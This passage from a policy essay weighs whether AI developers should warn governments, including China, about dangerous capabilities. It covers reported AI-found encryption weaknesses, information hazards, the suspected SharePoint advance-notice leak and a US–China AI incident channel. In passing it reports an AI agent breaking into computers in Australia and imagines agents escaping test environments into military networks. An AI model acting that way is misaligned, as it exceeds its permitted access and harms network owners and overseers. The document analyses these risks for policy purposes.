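| 2 December | NSA | The private discoveries add to a "significant threat" | Official, without evidence |
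| 2 December | NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director's office | No "immediate and widespread threat" | Official, without evidence |
| 2 December | A US official | The NSA's warning is not about Anthropic's papers | Unnamed source; Britain confirmed it the next day |
| 2 December | Eight technology companies | Organisations should upgrade as soon as possible | Official company statement |
| By 3 December | Matthew Prince | Cloudflare received a briefing | On the record |
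| 3 December | Ollie Whitehouse | The discovery is new, valid and separate from the papers | On the record, without evidence |
| 3 December | *Financial Times* | OpenAI and Anthropic made the discoveries; RSA-2048 is intact | Second-hand; sources unclear |
| 3 December | *New York Times* | The NSA asked both companies to pause research | Unnamed sources, third-hand |

### What other governments knew

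Britain learned of the private discoveries from the NSA and, as far as Whitehouse's account goes, not from a developer. He gave no date, so it is unclear whether the NCSC already knew on the morning of 2 December, when its public advice was still about Anthropic's papers.

His account also leaves open whether the NSA told the other Five Eyes countries. According to iTnews, the NSA's guidance cites Australian advice on what to ask suppliers about post-quantum encryption. Australia could have written that advice without knowing of any discovery. It is also not known what, if anything, the European Union, its members, Japan or China heard in private. Under the usual rules on shared intelligence, Britain probably would have needed American consent to tell them.

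A government that received no private warning could still follow the NSA's public advice, which doesn't require knowing which algorithm is weak. The NSA advises organisations to start by listing where they use encryption. They should then move their web servers to TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol that protects web connections, replace certificates, sign software again with the new methods, and isolate equipment they cannot upgrade.

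TLS 1.3 matters because it supports *hybrid* key exchange, which combines a conventional method with a post-quantum one, so an attacker has to break both to read the traffic. Hybrids also address the concern that AI has weakened the old encryption and cast doubt on the new. If the private discoveries break the elliptic-curve part, the lattice part still protects the data. If someone later improves Anthropic's attack, the elliptic-curve part may still protect it. Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT, another member of the review group, recommended such combinations.

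Many people will get the new protection without their governments doing anything. Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70 percent of British internet traffic, and that devices with automatic updates will receive the rest. Hardware is harder to update, and the NSA warned that a device's built-in check on its own software may be impossible to change after purchase. A government that is about to buy 10,000 routers or passport readers therefore needs the warning now, even if it never learns what the discovery was.

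### Were the agencies right to withhold the details?

Some of the confusion could have been avoided without revealing any secrets. For about a day, the only direct statement that the NSA's warning was not about Anthropic's papers came from one unnamed official, quoted in a *Wall Street Journal* report that Hindustan Times reprinted. Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* linked the warning to the Anthropic research anyway. Tangermann's headline said AI labs had "broken" major encryption protocols, although his article says no company has publicly announced such a breakthrough. Whitehouse corrected the mistake about Anthropic's research on the record, in one sentence that did not reveal how any attack works. The American agencies could have included that sentence in their own statement.

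More independent experts had to explain what the agencies had not said. Geller (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that they agreed there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption, but that businesses should still upgrade quickly. They could advise this only because upgrading would be sensible whatever the discovery was.

Cryptocurrencies show why a private briefing is not always enough. Techkoll, citing the *New York Times*, reports that Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies fell after the warnings. Bitcoin relies on elliptic-curve signatures, and someone who could work out a secret key from a public one could spend the owner's coins. No company can update Bitcoin the way Apple updates its phones, because Bitcoin's users and developers have to agree on a change in public. They can't judge whether a change is worth making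 if nobody will describe the danger. Coinbase, a large exchange, had told customers that Anthropic's quantum research posed no immediate threat to Bitcoin, but it could not honestly give the same assurance about discoveries it knew nothing about.

Craig Gidney's case for open publication applies here too, since every foreign codebreaker could learn from the announcement that there was something to find. The agencies accepted some of the risk of publishing without giving outside cryptographers the means to check the claim. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* points out another risk, that thieves might steal any new code-breaking algorithm from the company laboratories that discover it.

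The case for delay is that nobody can replace encryption in a few weeks. Britain's target of January 2031 is about 49 months after the announcement. A secret kept for two months, as Google's quantum circuits were, would cover 4 percent of that time, and one kept for two years would cover about half. But the first months matter more than later ones, because the eight companies can quickly switch a great deal of traffic through routine updates. Publishing a working attack before they had done so would be reckless if anyone could run it on ordinary computers.

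The most important fact still missing is therefore whether an attack needs a quantum computer. Only a small group knows the answer, and it doesn't include most governments. If a quantum computer is needed, no one can use the attack until a capable machine exists, and publication would do little harm for now beyond helping adversaries plan. Otherwise, a well-funded state might already be able to use it, which makes secrecy easier to defend.

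The agencies could have given other governments more information while still withholding the method. They could have set a date for publishing the details, as Anthropic did for the software flaws that Mythos found, and released a hash of the technical report. They could also have asked a few cryptographers from allied countries to read the report in confidence and state publicly how serious the finding was. Anthropic had just done much the same with its lattice papers, which covered the less urgent of the two findings.

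## What harm can disclosure do, and is a rival government a special case?

American and British officials withheld the details of the encryption discoveries because accurate information can help people do harm. The philosopher Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, calls this an *information hazard*, a risk that arises because true information spreads or might spread. He lists more than 30 kinds, three of which cover most of what a warning to a government can give away.

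### Learning how, learning that, learning where

With a *data hazard*, people learn how to do something harmful, for example from a pathogen's genetic sequence or working attack code. With an *idea hazard*, they learn only that it is possible. That can be enough for a well-equipped group, which can work out the details once it knows the effort won't be wasted. With an *attention hazard*, they learn which information to focus on. The facts may already be public, but an attacker has many methods to choose from and saves a lot of time if someone points out the best one.

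Suppose a model finds a way to take control of a common make of insulin pump over a hospital's wireless network. The news that AI can hijack medical devices is an idea hazard, the make of the pump is an attention hazard, and the code is a data hazard. A health ministry doesn't need the code, but it can't disconnect the right pumps without knowing the make, so the developer has to accept the attention hazard if it wants the ministry to act. Bostrom also noted that the better defenders identify their greatest weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions are to an adversary. With a model like Mythos Preview, an attacker who knew only the make of the pump might find the flaw within days.

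Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to keep information secret often backfire, because an adversary who notices them may conclude that the information is valuable. If the NSA did ask OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, news of the request gave foreign codebreakers a reason to spend more on the subject.

### The suspected leak before the SharePoint attacks

Since 2008 the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) has given security companies early details of flaws in Microsoft's products, so that their software can block attacks as soon as a flaw becomes public. At least a dozen members were Chinese. Mei Danowski, who studies China's security industry, says in The Wire China's *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (2025) that two of the oldest Chinese firms were reasonable choices if they were not under sanctions. But the article adds that Chinese security companies are more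 willing than others to get involved in offensive hacking.

In July 2025 hackers exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents, to break into more than 400 companies and government agencies. The victims included the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, according to a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal, *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025). In *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025), Microsoft blamed two Chinese state groups and a third group, probably also based in China, that installed ransomware.

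Microsoft released its first patches on 8 July. Help Net Security's *Microsoft pins on-prem SharePoint attacks on Chinese threat actors* reports that the security firm Check Point saw an attempted attack on a major Western government on 7 July. The attackers therefore could not have learned of the flaws by studying the patches. Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, which buys and reports software flaws, told Reuters that MAPP members had received notices on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw* reports that he thought the most likely explanation was that a member had used this information to create the attack.

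The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't prove a leak. Microsoft said it had "multiple working theories". A Vietnamese researcher had demonstrated an attack on SharePoint at a hacking contest in Berlin in May, so other hackers knew that SharePoint had an exploitable flaw. The public also doesn't know which members received which notice. If the Chinese firms heard only on 7 July, somebody would have had to turn the information into a working attack within hours. A leak would explain only the first attempts, because most of the known break-ins seem to have come later in the month, when anyone could study the patches.

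Secrets had leaked from MAPP before. In 2012 Microsoft accused a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPtech, of breaking its nondisclosure agreement and exposing a serious flaw in Windows. In 2021 Microsoft suspected at least two other Chinese members of leaking details of flaws in its Exchange email servers before a worldwide hacking campaign.

This time Microsoft changed the rules for members in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government. They no longer receive "proof of concept" code, which demonstrates an attack. According to Microsoft's current rules, they get general information six hours before a patch, whereas other members can get detailed guidance up to five days ahead, or earlier still by invitation. (In August 2025 the company had said that the restricted members would hear only when the patch came out.)

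The six-hour notice matters because China requires firms to report flaws to the ministry within two days. Alibaba Cloud's punishment over Log4j suggested that the ministry expects firms to report flaws even in other companies' products. A Chinese firm that learned of the SharePoint flaws on 24 June and followed the rule would have told the ministry by 26 June, 12 days before the patch. With six hours' notice, the same firm can wait until the patch is public and still report on time.

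AI developers could copy this rule. It restricts companies because of the laws they work under, not their nationality, and it gives them a less detailed warning rather than none. But it puts the Chinese firms' customers at greater risk. A hospital in Chengdu may depend on a company that had six hours to prepare a defence, while a competitor elsewhere had five days.

If each recipient of a warning independently has a 1 percent chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 5 percent with five recipients and 24 percent with 27, the number of EU member states.

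Even a government that leaks nothing can do harm by using a flaw before the software's makers have fixed it. Friendly governments do this too. *The Washington Post* reported that the NSA had used a flaw in Windows for more than five years. After the agency learned that someone had stolen its attack tool, it told Microsoft, which issued a patch in March 2017. Hackers published the tool in April, and in May a program called WannaCry used it to lock computers around the world, including many in British hospitals. The NSA had not learned of the flaw from an AI developer, but an agency that did would be tempted to use it in the same way. Developers should therefore report a flaw to the software's maintainers first, and give the details only to governments that need them to protect their own systems.

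### How one false alarm weakens the next warning

A false alarm makes people pay for precautions they didn't need and makes the next warning harder to believe. Even a vague rumour can move markets, as the fall in Bitcoin before the encryption announcements suggests.

The government in the earlier example thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a new model is dangerous and acts if its belief rises above 30 percent. Suppose it doesn't know whether the developer is careful and warns about 20 percent of harmless models, or alarmist and warns about 80 percent of them. If it considers both equally likely, it expects the developer to warn about half of all harmless models. A warning then raises its belief to 33 percent, as before, so it acts.

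If the warning turns out to be false, the government now thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the developer is alarmist, because an alarmist developer was four times as likely as a careful one to issue it. The government therefore expects warnings about 68 percent of harmless models (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). The next warning raises its belief that the model is dangerous to only 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.68), or 27 percent, so in this example a single mistake is enough to make the government ignore the developer. The developer can repair the damage by saying that its next harmless model is harmless. A careful developer is four times as likely to do that as an alarmist one, so the government's opinion of the developer returns to where it started.

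Real governments may be more or less forgiving than this one. They may also mistake a successful warning for a false one, for example if hospitals install a patch in time and nobody breaks in. A developer can guard against this by saying beforehand what evidence would show that the danger was real, such as failed attacks recorded in the hospitals' logs.

### When disclosure does more good than harm

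Suppose that if a developer says nothing, the chance that somebody misuses a capability is 0.6 and the misuse would cause 100 units of harm. The expected loss is 0.6 × 100, or 60. Disclosure gives attackers ideas, which raises the chance to 0.7, but it also lets defenders prepare, which halves the harm. The expected loss falls to 0.7 × 50, or 35, so the developer should disclose.

If the chance of misuse without disclosure is only 0.05, the expected loss is 0.05 × 100, or 5. Disclosure raises the chance to 0.15, and the expected loss rises to 0.15 × 50, or 7.5. Defenders prepare just as well as before, but the warning created most of the risk they are preparing for.

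In general, if p is the chance of misuse without disclosure, d the increase that disclosure causes, and r the share of the harm that preparation prevents, disclosure reduces the expected loss when

(p + d)(1 − r) < p

With d = 0.1 and r = 0.5, p has to be above 0.1. The last column of the table shows what happens if preparation prevents only a tenth of the harm.

| Chance of misuse without disclosure | Loss without disclosure | Loss with disclosure, if preparation halves the harm | Loss with disclosure, if preparation prevents a tenth of it |
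|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 | 7.5 | 13.5 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 18 |
| 0.3 | 30 | 20 | 36 |
| 0.6 | 60 | 35 | 63 |

If recipients can do little with a warning, disclosure doesn't reduce the loss, however likely misuse already is. So before sending a government dangerous details, a developer should ask what that government could do with the warning.

When recipients can prepare well, the decision to disclose depends largely on how soon others would find the capability themselves. Older evidence on software flaws suggests a fairly low chance of rediscovery within a year. In 2017 RAND estimated that outsiders had found about 6 percent of a stockpile of secret flaws after a year, while researchers at Harvard estimated that somebody rediscovers 15 to 20 percent of flaws within a year. The 0.1 in the example falls between these estimates. But they date from before AI models could find thousands of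 flaws in a few weeks, and the chance is probably much higher now. An outsider needed only two months to match Google's secret quantum circuits, though he knew that they existed. A developer that decides to stay silent should set a date for reconsidering, because the chance grows as other developers' models improve.

The developer can also lower d by leaving the method out of the warning. If such a warning raises the chance of misuse by only 0.01 and still halves the harm, the loss in the low-chance case falls from 5 to 0.06 × 50, or 3. A short warning can therefore be worthwhile even when a full technical report would do more harm than good.

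### What a rival can safely learn

Disclosure to a rival government is more dangerous because its hackers may use what they learn, but withholding the warning achieves less if its laboratories would soon make the same discovery anyway. The example counts harm to everyone equally, but an American official who counts only harm to Americans would see little direct benefit in Chinese hospitals preparing, unless an attack on them would spread.

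*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) covers four risks of joint safety research. The research could make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival in particular to catch up, expose other national secrets, or give the rival a chance to do damage, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software. The table gives the paper's judgement of four research areas.

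| Area | Example | A main danger with a rival | Suitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking how much computing power a developer used to train a model | Inspectors could learn how a data centre protects itself | Good |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | Each side may push for rules that favour its own companies | Good |
| Infrastructure | Shared computers for safety research | The rival could use them to build harmful systems | Lower |
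| Evaluation | Joint tests of a model's abilities | Testers could reveal how to get the most out of a model | Lower |

These ratings are expert judgements, not measurements, and they concern research more than warnings. But they suggest a distinction between a test's result and its method. Bucknall and colleagues point out that the instruction to "think step by step" greatly improved models' performance on many tasks, so a technique that testers use to find a model's limits can also make the model better. A developer who wants a dangerous ability can also use a precise test of it as a target. An American company could tell the Chinese government that a model had completed a simulated attack in three of ten attempts without sharing the prompts and tools used.

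Rivals have shared safety technology before. According to Bucknall and colleagues, in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without permission. The early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked, and the United States had a reason to share them, because an accidental Soviet explosion could have started a war that killed Americans. A similar technology for AI might be a method for detecting when an AI agent has escaped from its test environment.

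A rival government's request for a briefing would be much easier to grant than a request to use the model. If the Chinese government asked to use Mythos, even a closely supervised test would show its officials which prompts worked best.

### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons.

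On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York. The talks left out American export controls on chips (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Five days later, after a summit in Washington, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence" that was due to continue by November (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). The announcement gave no starting date and did not specify which incidents count or what each side would share (InfoCom, *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ*, 2026).

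Since then, the two governments have discussed the channel more than they have visibly acted on it. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected them to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

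When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer communication on AI's safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions, but no written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced that the channel was working or that the dialogue had formally met. Their next chance was the G20 summit in Miami that month, where the two presidents were expected to meet, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

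VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* asked specialists what might trigger an alert. Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge suggested an AI agent breaking into computers in either country, as OpenAI's agent did in Australia. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The Medicare breach would meet Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's.

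Triolo also said that both governments would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents. The United States has no such federal requirement, so an American official with a direct line to Beijing could still have no incident reports to share.

A rival government must also believe the alert. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, Washington could say it was an accident, but it might say the same about a deliberate attack that China had caught. The explanation would be much more convincing if Washington gave it before China noticed the break-in and included the agent's logs, because a government that was spying on purpose would be reluctant to give up its access.

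Even if the channel works, it might not carry warnings about dangerous capabilities. The White House described it as a channel for incidents, and a discovery like the ones about encryption, which apparently had not hurt anybody, may not count as an incident.

### Unofficial dialogues

Scientists can discuss subjects that their governments are not ready to negotiate. Diplomats call such talks *track II*. The best known on AI are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which have brought Western and Chinese researchers together since October 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, including helping people to build weapons of mass destruction. Bucknall and colleagues note that a later meeting, in Venice, singled out research on verification as a possible area of cooperation. (Some of the paper's contributors work for the Safe AI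 Forum, which organises the dialogues, so they have an interest in seeing them succeed.)

These meetings could help with a warning because Chinese officials are more likely to believe a scientist at Tsinghua University than an American company. A false alarm would harm the scientist too, as it would a credible messenger in Kydd's model. The scientist could also tell the developer which claims the Chinese government would doubt, so that the developer could send better evidence.

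Track II meetings are badly suited to urgent or secret information. They take place only every few months, and nobody there can order a patch. The American participants may also need an export licence before they discuss technical details, and they risk suspicion like that which fell on Bohr. The meetings are probably most useful before a warning is needed, for example for agreeing on what counts as an incident and which test results both sides would accept.

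### The arguments for and against warning a rival

The strongest reason to warn China is that some dangers affect both China and the United States, and the Chinese government has authority over developers that the US government cannot control. If Chinese officials understood what a new capability could do, they might stop a Chinese company from publishing the weights of a model that had it, which would protect Americans too.

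A warning can also prevent a misunderstanding. If an AI agent escaped from a test and entered a military network, the intrusion would look very much like an attack by the agent's home country. Bessent said that one purpose of the dialogue was to prevent misunderstandings. A warning about such an incident would reveal almost nothing, because the victim could find much of the evidence on its own computers.

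The main argument against disclosure is that China might respond by speeding up its own work. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations says in VOA's report that China is close enough to the United States to believe that it can catch up. Proof that a capability exists could persuade Chinese leaders to fund a project they had doubted. This argument is weaker when the developer has already announced the capability publicly, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, because a private warning then adds little to the incentive to race. A warning is more likely to spur a rival when it reveals a finding that nobody outside the company knew about.

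Bostrom suggests that military secrets may leak faster the further ahead a country gets, so that it can perhaps stay only about one generation of weapons ahead of its rivals. Rushing to the next generation would then only give both sides more destructive weapons sooner. If AI works the same way, an official who fears a race should worry more about how fast American companies build new models than about what they tell Beijing.

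The sender of a warning may also lose an advantage. An American agency that knows of a flaw in Chinese government software can use it to gather intelligence until China repairs it. American officials may reasonably want to keep that advantage, but an AI developer has no duty to preserve it for them, and the same software may run in hospitals. Under a rule like the American duty to warn, which applies regardless of who the victim is, the developer would not have to weigh the two governments' interests each time.

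The encryption discoveries are the hardest case, because the flaw is so useful to a codebreaking agency. If an American company told the Chinese government which algorithm was weak and how to attack it, Chinese intelligence could try the attack on foreign messages it had already stored. China can already get the most useful part of the warning from the NSA's public advice, so an American developer has little reason to send the rest until other governments have had time to upgrade their encryption.
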